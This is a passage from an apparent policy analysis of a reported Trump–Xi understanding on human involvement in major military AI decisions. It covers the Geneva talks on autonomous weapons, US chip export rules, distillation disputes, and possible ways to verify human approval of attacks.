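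The American paper argued that governments could revise a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. Russia maintained that existing law covers autonomous weapons. It also pointed to an earlier paper in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

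Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was then weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had put brackets, which mark disagreement, around all the operative parts of a plan to negotiate a protocol by 2028. On Friday, supporters of a treaty offered a "framework protocol", then a plain protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the experts' task in the draft was still to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had been replaced by "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

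Løvold openly favours a treaty, and some of this account rests on what delegates said in the corridors, because the decisive sessions were private. But Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises The Guardian, also attributes the collapse to Russian objections. Because Russia refused the two o'clock draft, the United States avoided a difficult choice, and it is unclear whether the American delegation would have accepted the draft.

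Under the final decision, the expert group is to write an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that the text should spell out how the law of armed conflict applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states can implement it. The experts will also consider whether that law needs further development. Their 2028 report is to recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027.

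Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it an "empty agreement". Thöni has a point, because the experts will now write a text, whereas previously they only had to list what one might contain. But they must also agree by consensus on what legal form to recommend for it, so Russia or the United States can block a treaty again in 2028.

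### China in Geneva

Jurist and Løvold name the United States and Russia, not China, as the main opponents of a treaty mandate. The final decision was adopted, so the Chinese delegation did not block it. Neither fact shows that China wanted a treaty, because a government with doubts can stay quiet while others object.

China's written positions are general. In a working paper for the 2025 meeting of CCW states, China (2025) called strengthening conventional arms control an "urgent task" and asked for a thorough review of how states were carrying out the convention. In its arms-control white paper that November, as published by China Daily, it supported better legal mechanisms that balance humanitarian concerns with each country's security needs. Russia makes much the same argument about balance, which a government could use to support a modest protocol or to delay one indefinitely.

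### How the two countries have voted

The UN General Assembly, by contrast, can adopt a resolution by majority vote. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Abstained |
| 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Did not oppose |
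| 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Abstained |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Abstained |

The American vote changed after Trump returned to office, but the resolutions had also become more demanding. The main request in the 2023 text was for a report from the UN Secretary-General. The resolution the Assembly adopted in December 2024 set up informal talks in New York, according to *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024). In October 2026 the committee urged CCW states to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against that resolution.

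The 163 votes overstate the support for a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) reports that 50 states, including France and Germany, called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate. During the conference the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The 50 states that called for the strict mandate do not include the United States or China.

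Governments have also written voluntary principles on military AI. In February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general "call to action" at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in The Hague. The United States launched its own Political Declaration there. It calls for military AI to operate within a responsible human chain of command, and for senior officials to oversee uses with serious consequences. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China had not.

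At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed the final text and China declined. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of non-binding principles that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Neither the United States nor China signed. Nine months later, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on a similar idea.

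The two governments' refusal in Spain is only weak evidence against Bessent's account, because they may have objected to something other than the document's main principle. China has long been wary of American-led initiatives, and the Trump administration dislikes multilateral rules on AI. A private understanding between the two presidents avoids both problems. The refusal does suggest, however, that neither government was eager to put such a principle in writing.

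### The UN text and Bessent's words

On 4 September 2026 the CCW experts adopted their report by consensus, so neither the United States nor China blocked it. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, this description excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose both the specific target and the timing.

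| | UN experts' text | Bessent's account |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Weapon systems that can select and attack targets, causing death | Military decisions, actions and operations |
| Size of action | No minimum | "Major" actions and operations; "any" decision in one version |
| Role for people | Responsible human command and control | A human "involved" |
| Practical limits | Types of target, duration, area and scale; a way to stop the system where feasible | None, apart from the limit on autonomy |
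| Responsibility | People remain responsible and cannot pass it to a machine | Not mentioned |

For weapons, the UN text is better than Bessent's launch rule in almost every respect. If a navy released 200 armed drones to search a strait for enemy boats, the launch rule would require only that a person took part in starting the operation. The UN text also covers how long the drones may search, how far they may go, what they may attack and whether anyone can recall them.

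Bessent's wording covers some things that the UN text leaves out. An attack that disabled a country's satellites or power grid might kill nobody directly, but on most readings it would still be a major military action. A nuclear launch is the clearest case his rule covers, but CCW negotiators work on conventional weapons. His rule could also apply to planning software, which the UN text mostly leaves out when a person picks the target and the time.

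It is unclear which systems the UN text covers. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, notes that earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon. The final wording requires only that the components operate together. In a network where any sensor may feed any weapon, it may be impossible to know in advance which combination counts as the autonomous weapon. Software like Maven might then count as part of an autonomous weapon if a drone could act on the software's output without an operator.

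The UN experts' September report lists elements of a possible instrument. It is not settled law either, and accepting those elements commits a government to very little. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down". The ICRC complained that the experts had mostly restated general principles and had left out a ban on unpredictable weapons despite wide support for one.

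Still, the November conference formally endorsed these elements, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. So within hours of Bessent's interview, the American and Chinese delegations accepted a document that contains more about human control of weapons than anything he attributed to their presidents.

### Whether anyone in Geneva cited Shenzhen

No delegation, UN official or campaign group is known to have cited the Shenzhen understanding in Geneva. On 18 November, the day before Trump and Xi met, the ICRC warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control. After the conference, the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as weak, Jurist reported.

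The timing explains part of this. Copies of Reuters' story on Bessent appeared at about seven on Friday evening in Geneva, ten hours before the conference ended. By then, delegates were arguing over single words. A diplomat may have mentioned the understanding in private. But if Washington had wanted to use it in Geneva, it could have told its delegation before Bessent went on television. There is no public sign that it did.

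### Whether the understanding helps or hinders a wider rule

The understanding could help the talks because they run by consensus. Either country can block a protocol, so an agreement between them removes one possible source of deadlock. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the treaty was ready for signature within a year. A change of policy by one large power can help too. In September 1995 the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently, and six weeks later CCW states adopted a protocol banning them.

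Some UN officials also see value in talks between Washington and Beijing. In July, with global rules stalled, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute called for pragmatic dialogue on AI warfare (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*).

However, other governments had a draft treaty to work from in 1967 and a published policy in 1995. Trump and Xi have given them nothing as exact. Agreement between two powers is also not always enough. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed banning radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, but the proposal never became a treaty. In Geneva, Russia could have blocked the mandate even if Washington and Beijing had both supported it.

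Critics of a bilateral formula could argue that it gives both governments an excuse to avoid a protocol. An American diplomat could tell the expert group that a protocol is unnecessary because the leading powers have already settled the principle. "Involved" might also become the standard, and the many countries that want meaningful human control would then have to argue against it. That standard would suit the American preference for voluntary rules, which Trump restated in Shenzhen when he rejected global regulation of AI, and China could accept it without changing its narrow definition.

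So far there is little evidence for this either. The United States proposed its non-binding text two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, and no American or Chinese diplomat is known to have used the understanding as a reason to avoid a treaty. They hardly need another reason, because the consensus rule already lets either country block a treaty. The understanding has probably done little to help or hinder the Geneva talks.

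The Trump–Xi understanding could matter more if supporters of a treaty give up on the CCW, as Løvold thinks they should. Governments went outside the CCW to negotiate treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and produced strong bans that the United States, China and Russia have never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way would probably not bind the United States or China either, leaving only their own understandings to restrain them in a conflict with each other.

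The expert group's session in March gives both governments an early chance to show what they meant in Shenzhen. They could jointly propose a sentence requiring a person to approve certain kinds of attack, which other delegations could try to strengthen. If the American delegation instead cites the presidents' understanding as a reason to keep the text voluntary, that will be the first real evidence for the critics' view.

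## Chip controls, spying allegations and the AI race

Bessent told CNBC that the agreement on military operations had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries, and he defended new limits on China's access to American chips. He also said US AI companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against cyberattacks using "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. The Shenzhen understanding may cover such attacks, since a cyberattack can be a major military action.

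### The chip rule of 19 November

On 16 November the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of sensitive technology, filed a rule on rented computing power. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi.

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But a Chinese company could still rent such chips in a data centre abroad and use them over the internet. BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a way to stop this workaround.

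According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The data centre can be in any country. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 chip scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, so the rule covers any serious training run but exempts small customers.

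Suppose a Japanese company buys 5,000 H200s for a data centre in Osaka and plans to rent 2,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. The seller needs a licence if it knows about the plan. If the Japanese company buys the chips for Japanese customers and takes on the Chinese client later, that change of use also needs a licence. Renting out only 500 chips would not need one, unless the client also used linked data centres that took the total over the threshold.

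Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, mostly because BIS fears that buyers there could pass the chips on to China. Companies with US headquarters can be exempt.

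The Chinese commerce ministry responded on 17 November, two days before the summit. It accused Washington of departing from the presidents' "important consensus" and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China's Defence Ministry uses the same stock phrase for relations between the two militaries, so Beijing, at least publicly, treats chips and military contacts as parts of one relationship.

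BIS announced that the chip rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury, which Bessent heads, and the National Security Council. The rule took effect the day before he announced the understanding. He may have seen no contradiction between the two, but Chinese officials were dealing with him on both subjects.

### The H200 and China's orders

The H200 is a powerful Nvidia chip, though not the company's most advanced. Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licences to sell it to China. BIS then began considering applications case by case, with conditions such as testing in the United States and safeguards on remote access, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

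Bessent told CNBC that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence. He said there had been "a paucity of orders" because Chinese companies were trying to develop their own chips. He thought they were "probably many years behind" in doing so.

A House committee report gives a different impression of demand. According to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties by 11 May. That was about a quarter of the at least 3.4 million chips the two sellers had asked to supply. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, and the Pentagon has identified both companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

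Bessent could still be right about the orders. Approval did not guarantee sales, and Nvidia described its actual shipments as limited. By the week of the summit, it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Chinese companies may also have wanted the chips more than their government did. The Associated Press had reported that it was uncertain whether Beijing would let them buy the chips in large numbers.

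A week before the summit, Bessent had described a different limit on chip sales, telling CNBC that Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100, according to Catalini and Rugaber (2026), in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*. The H200 is an improved H100 with more memory, and Trump had allowed its sale that year. Bessent may have mixed up the names, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely heavily on his exact words about military AI either.

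### The allegations about Nvidia's former chief

According to AsiaOne's *China dismisses a spy plot claim involving Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), The New York Times reported in early November that Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had acknowledged to the company's board a relationship with a business executive. The newspaper reported that US intelligence had determined she was gathering information for Beijing. She had worked for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that gives Chinese firms remote access to advanced chips. Nvidia began investigating reports that Huang was the "target of a foreign intelligence effort", according to Associated Press' *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy* (2026). Huang resigned on 12 November.

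China's Foreign Ministry called the spying allegation "groundless" and a smear, according to Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026). AFP's *China says US using spy claims to justify technology 'blockade'* (2026) reported that by the day of the resignation, Beijing was also accusing Washington of using such claims as a pretext for a technological "blockade". US authorities are investigating Megaspeed over possible diversion of chips to China. The company said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such exports, and now says it takes its duty to comply with US export law "extremely seriously".

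The central claims remain publicly unproven, and the intelligence behind them is secret. News reports differ on whether US intelligence had identified the woman as working for Beijing or only suspected it. No public evidence shows that Huang knew of any espionage or that anyone obtained confidential information through him. Huang had successfully lobbied Trump to allow H200 sales to China, but any chip maker would want access to such a large market, so the lobbying is not evidence of Chinese influence.

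The controversy matters for chip policy mainly because it drew attention to Megaspeed's business. Officials had been arguing about the company for months. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that at a White House Situation Room meeting on 5 November, Bessent asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why Megaspeed was not on the department's list of companies that pose security concerns, and Lutnick said he would look into it. Their unnamed sources said Lutnick had spent a year undoing other officials' efforts against the company because he feared escalating the trade war with China.

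On 13 November Bessent made the dispute public, telling CNBC he was frustrated by the delay. He said the Treasury, State and Defense departments had all wanted to list Megaspeed but Commerce "has the pen". Commerce did not immediately respond to Catalini and Rugaber. A week later, after the Shenzhen trip, Bessent played down the differences and said officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions".

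Axios's sources say an American official held back a security measure for the sake of trade with China. If they are right, the episode is evidence against Bessent's claim that security and competition can be kept separate. A president who wanted a tariff deal could also ignore a breach of the rule on military AI.

Bessent said the allegations about Huang did not come up between Trump and Xi. Leaving out this awkward subject may have made it easier for them to agree on others, but it doesn't show that the two governments trusted each other more than before.

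### The copying accusations

The two governments were also arguing about distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Distillation is also a common research technique, though American companies' terms of use restrict it.

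In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that the companies had made millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, partly through proxy services that hid where the requests came from. They thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this, but did not accuse it of ordering the campaigns.

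China had already answered a similar charge in July, when its commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). In October the ministry objected to US sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets and to an order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In the same statement, it attributed the success of Chinese companies to long-term research and investment and urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue. China therefore wanted the talks to continue despite the sanctions, but also seemed to expect them to address its commercial complaints.

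Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) pointed out that copying could also weaken the chip controls, because a developer that learns from American models can do more with the chips it has.

The dispute extends to military AI. In August a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Papers and patents do not show that the PLA has put these systems into service, but they make it hard to separate commercial AI from military AI, since American officials can see each improvement in a Chinese model as a possible military gain.

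### Can rivals keep a safety rule while they compete?

The best argument for Bessent's claim is that rivals can compete and still both want to avoid an accidental war. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972, about two weeks after President Richard Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships were docked. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet, and the Soviet navy kept growing. The two navies kept holding their yearly reviews of incidents after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when much other cooperation stopped.

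Bessent's launch rule resembles that agreement, since it would let both countries build as many drones and train as many models as they like. Each could see the point of the rule without trusting the other very much, because a president who lets software start a war also endangers his own country.

The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly built an enormous germ weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. A naval captain could see whether a Soviet destroyer had come too close, but nobody in Washington could see inside a Soviet laboratory. Software in a command centre is also hard to observe from outside.

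Whether competition undermines a rule depends on what a government gains by breaking it. Considering only military advantage and accidents, a government gains from taking the person out of a decision if the advantage it expects is greater than its own expected loss from the accidents this makes more likely. For the decision to start a war, the advantage is usually small, since leaders normally have time to make it, and the expected loss is enormous. For a drone fighting other drones, a few seconds may decide which one survives, so the advantage may well be greater than the expected loss.

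Distrust makes *g* larger, because a slow force is in more danger if its opponent has already automated. Suppose automating gives an advantage of 1 if the opponent keeps people involved and 7 if it does not, and the expected loss from accidents is 3. A government that believes its opponent has secretly automated with probability *p* expects an advantage of 1 + 6*p*, so it gains from automating if *p* is above one third. These numbers are invented to illustrate how two governments that would both prefer to keep people involved could each automate out of fear of the other. Public accusations of spying and theft give each country more reason to suspect that the other would cheat on a military rule, though they do not prove that either would.

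A government can also break off safety talks to punish its rival over an unrelated dispute. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military talks with the United States, including those on safety at sea. China could respond to a chip rule in the same way, and the Super Intelligence Dialogue would be an easy target because the same senior officials handle trade and AI.

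### The evidence of November and December

So far, the disputes have not stopped the two governments from talking. China threatened countermeasures on 17 November, but Xi still met Trump two days later. American and Chinese officers also held their Shanghai talks on safety at sea that week, under the mechanism that China had suspended in 2022. The Shanghai talks are the best evidence for Bessent's view, because China had a fresh grievance and did not cancel them over it.

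This evidence covers only a few weeks, when both presidents wanted a successful summit. China may be saving its response for the tariff negotiations in Miami, or waiting to see how many licences BIS grants. The more serious test could come after 17 February, when Chinese companies may start to lose computing power they already rent.

There is no sign that the understanding has slowed the competition in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon memo of 30 November on the Autonomous Warfare Command emphasised cheap drones in large numbers, and China has announced no change to its own programmes. Both countries can race to build drones and still keep the launch rule. But competition gives both militaries a strong reason to ignore any limit on what the drones may do once an operation has begun.

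## Whether compliance could be checked, and how analysts responded

Neither government has publicly proposed a way to check whether the other keeps to the Shenzhen understanding, and Bessent described none in the remarks Reuters quoted in its bdnews24 story. With secure records and some cooperation, inspectors could check after an attack whether a person had approved it, but they could not reliably confirm beforehand that a weapon would wait for approval.

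### Why missiles are easier to check

To cheat on New START, a country had to hide large, long-range missiles for years. Such missiles take months to build, and satellites can see their silos. The treaty also let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and on some visits inspectors picked a missile and counted its warheads.

Inspectors could sometimes identify a missile without opening its container. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same. Because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from a closed canister. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), such checks work because trained experts can compare a physical measurement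 with an objective standard. AI has no equivalent yet. Methods for studying what happens inside neural networks still do not produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

The same armed drone can wait for a person's order or choose its own targets, depending on its software. Altmann, a German physicist who studies disarmament, points out in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that armed forces would consider an inspection of that software much too intrusive. Even if they allowed one and the inspectors found nothing wrong, the owner could load a different version soon afterwards. He concludes that confirming compliance in advance is virtually impossible. He also quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which called arms control for AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended looking for ways to verify it.

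Bessent's launch rule raises a different problem, because the person it requires may be in a headquarters far from any weapon. Outsiders would have to find out who gave the order and what that person knew at the time, and governments guard such information closely.

### Possible checks and the secrets they expose

| Check | What it could show | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging policies and definitions | Whether both governments mean the same thing by "involved" and "major" | Which attacks a force lets machines make |
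| Notifying exercises and inviting observers | Roughly how many people control how many drones | Tactics and equipment |
| Secure records of human approval | Whether a person ordered a particular attack | Sensor quality, reaction times and operators' names |
| Joint investigation of an incident | Whether a person or a machine caused it | Wreckage and recordings |
| Inspecting test procedures | Whether a force tests that its weapons wait for approval | The conditions in which a weapon holds fire |

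Exchanging policies would be the easiest first check. The Pentagon already publishes its main directive, so China would have to disclose more, beginning with who may authorise an autonomous attack. Each government could also write down how it would apply Bessent's rule to a jammed drone or a swarm. Altmann suggests adding a list of uncrewed weapons, modelled on European agreements under which states exchange photographs of their tanks and details such as weight and gun calibre. These exchanges could help the two governments discover a disagreement before a crisis, but they would not show what either force does in practice.

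Observers at an exercise could learn more. Suppose drones attack 60 separate targets within 30 seconds, and a person needs at least 20 seconds to consider each one. Approving every attack would take 1,200 seconds, or 40 people working at once. If the observers see only five operators, people cannot have considered each attack separately. Altmann lists such a mismatch as a possible sign of cheating in a real war, along with reactions that seem too fast for a person. However, 40 people at screens might just be watching, and a force could behave differently after the observers left.

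### Records of human approval

The most developed proposal for checking human control is a scheme that Altmann and Mark Gubrud put forward in 2013. It relies on a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing any part of the file produces a different code, and nobody can work out the file's contents from the code. The scheme would work like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and commander. The drone separately records when it fired. The country that owns the drone keeps both recordings.
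2. Software calculates a hash of each recording and stores it with the time.
3. The control station sends its hash to the drone straight after the attack. The copy stored on the drone is evidence that the two were in contact.
4. Inspectors from an international organisation periodically collect the hashes, but not the recordings.
5. Months later, when the recordings are no longer useful to an enemy, the inspectors ask for those of particular attacks. They recalculate the hashes, and any mismatch shows that someone has altered the recordings.

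Inspectors could choose recorded attacks at random. If 5 per cent of the recorded attacks lacked human approval, a check of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one. The recordings would also show how long the operator looked at each target, so inspectors could see whether approval took six minutes or a few seconds. Checking this goes further than Bessent's standard of involvement.

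The scheme would miss any attack the owner never recorded, and a hash cannot prove that a recording was genuine. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically and work out rules for weapons that destroy themselves when they attack. He expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. The bigger obstacle is political, since Washington and Beijing would have to let someone else hold the hashes. Altmann suggests a trusted intermediary could do this as a voluntary measure before any treaty exists.

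The two governments could adapt the method to the launch rule by hashing the written order for a major operation. A hash that arrived just before an attack would give the attack away, so each government could send one every day, covering all of that day's orders, even if there were none. After a disputed operation, it could produce the order and show that it had existed on the day the hash was sent. This would prove little about whether the person who signed the order understood it.

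### Investigations and tests

A joint investigation would expose secrets about only one event, but the two countries have a poor record of cooperating after incidents. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the two governments blamed each other for the collision. The EP-3 landed on Hainan, and its crew tried to destroy sensitive equipment before Chinese personnel boarded. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and the aircraft for about three months.

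Sam Bresnick, the CSET researcher who studied China's doubts about military AI, called the planned notification channel for AI incidents "unlikely to be useful" because China has difficulty sharing information and communicating in a crisis. His comment of 30 September appears in *Triumph or Procrastination?* (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a collection of views on the Washington summit.

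A government might also lie about the cause of an incident. It could blame software for an attack it had ordered, or hide its loss of control over a machine by claiming that an officer gave the order. Secure records made before the dispute would make both lies harder to sustain.

Inspectors could study how a force tests its weapons without seeing the weapons' software. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes an earlier text of Directive 3000.09, which already required rigorous checks of hardware and software, realistic tests and a legal review. Inspectors might watch engineers cut a drone's radio link to see whether it holds fire. If it does, however, the inspectors also learn that jamming can stop it.

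Any such result would apply only to the version tested. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026), which discusses AI-enabled weapons in Africa, recommends checking a weapon when the supplier delivers it and again after software updates. An African government could suspend or cancel the contract if the supplier's claims were false. The United States and China do not buy weapons from each other, so neither has that leverage.

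### Methods designed for large AI models

Much of the recent research on checking AI agreements concerns the development of large models, which requires thousands of specialised chips. Baker (2023) concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems could be as manageable as those of nuclear arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks on large-scale development and use, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) roughly estimates the feasibility and development time of various methods.

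These methods could help if the two countries agreed to limit the training of powerful models, but they would do little to verify compliance with Bessent's rule. A drone can use its own small chip to recognise a tank. Monitoring a data centre might reveal that an army was running a large planning model, but not whether a general had to approve the plan.

### Public reactions

By early December, no named specialist on military AI or China, arms-control group, member of Congress or Chinese scholar was known to have commented publicly on the Shenzhen understanding that Bessent described, though some may have done so in places that attracted little notice. There was no text to analyse, and Bessent spoke on a day when Trump's news conference and the summit with Putin dominated the news.

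The press mostly repeated Reuters' account. Udinmwen was more sceptical in TechRadar on 28 November, under a headline noting that neither side had explained how the rule would work.

Several prominent comments from that week concern the three-way declaration with Putin. Reuters published them on 19 November, the day before Bessent's interview, so they could not have been responses to it. According to The Korea Times, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the leaders' statement on nuclear war "positive" but wanted "much more than rhetoric". Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, was most interested in the declaration's challenge to international courts. Senator Charles Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the three-way summit "a historic embarrassment".

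Specialists did comment on AI after the September summit in Washington. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), 29 September). Bresnick thought the best outcome at that stage was for each side to better understand the other's position on AI safety. He also wrote that China suspects the United States of using talk of safety to keep China in second place.

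In September, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on developing, testing and using the most advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The Shenzhen understanding falls well short of that request because it is informal and sets no standards for developing or testing models.

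These comments and the research on arms control suggest four arguments about the value of a promise like Bessent's, though no prominent commentator is known to have applied them to Shenzhen.

### Whether it is empty talk

The understanding has no published text, procedure or penalty, and both militaries could probably follow the launch rule without changing anything they do. The charge that it changes little is strengthened by American resistance to binding rules in Geneva, which activists criticised in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL.

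A lack of oversight is common in arms control, however. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight, whether by independent inspection, self-reporting or consultation. That figure does not show how well governments kept those agreements.

Uninspected promises have sometimes led to large changes. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and destroy them. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections, but both countries withdrew thousands of weapons. The comparison makes the Shenzhen understanding look somewhat stronger than it is, because both leaders in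 1991 named the weapons in public and each had his own reasons to want them withdrawn.

The best evidence against the charge of empty talk would be a policy change that required a sacrifice, such as the Pentagon or the PLA giving up a planned weapon or requiring approval where it previously had not. Matching sentences in the Miami readouts would be weaker evidence, though they would settle whether Xi had accepted the rule.

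### Whether officials could build on it

A vague promise can give officials something to cite when they later ask for a firmer one. Wan and colleagues point to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which 111 states signed. They think it damaged the reputations of countries that used these weapons, even though Russia and Ukraine have both used them since. This approach would also fit Baker's advice on AI treaties, which is to build an incomplete system of checks first, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once governments are willing. For Shenzhen, that could mean exchanging definitions now and adding records of human approval later.

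The comparison with cluster munitions has a serious weakness, because those weapons leave unexploded bomblets that anyone can photograph, while a decision by software may leave no visible trace. Critics can't shame a government for a violation they don't know about. The history of inspection is also discouraging. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They think such agreements require mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable.

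If officials are building on the understanding, it should appear on the agenda of the Super Intelligence Dialogue or of the two militaries' 2027 maritime meeting. If nobody below the presidents has used it by the end of 2027, it probably wasn't a useful basis for further work.

### Whether it would restrain only one side

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that states may refuse to limit their own advanced AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, and Altmann has the same worry about weapons.

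Either country could prove the more cautious. A secret American breach would be more likely than a Chinese one to become public, because US officials talk to journalists and Congress can investigate. That gives Washington a stronger reason to comply. But PLA specialists' doubts about AI's reliability, and the Party's insistence on commanding the military, might make China cautious even without a promise to the United States.

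The best reply is that keeping a person in the decision to start a war makes a country safer from its own software's errors, whatever its rival does. This argument is weaker for fast drone combat, so it would be worrying if one military slowed a drone programme because of the understanding while the other fielded swarms too large for its operators to control.

### Whether it gives false reassurance

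Some coverage made the promise sound stronger than it was. Udinmwen's article also ran under a title in which Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans "in charge" of military AI, and the page's description put humans "in the loop". Bessent had said only that humans should be "involved". A reader who saw the stronger phrases could easily conclude that the two governments had dealt with the problem.

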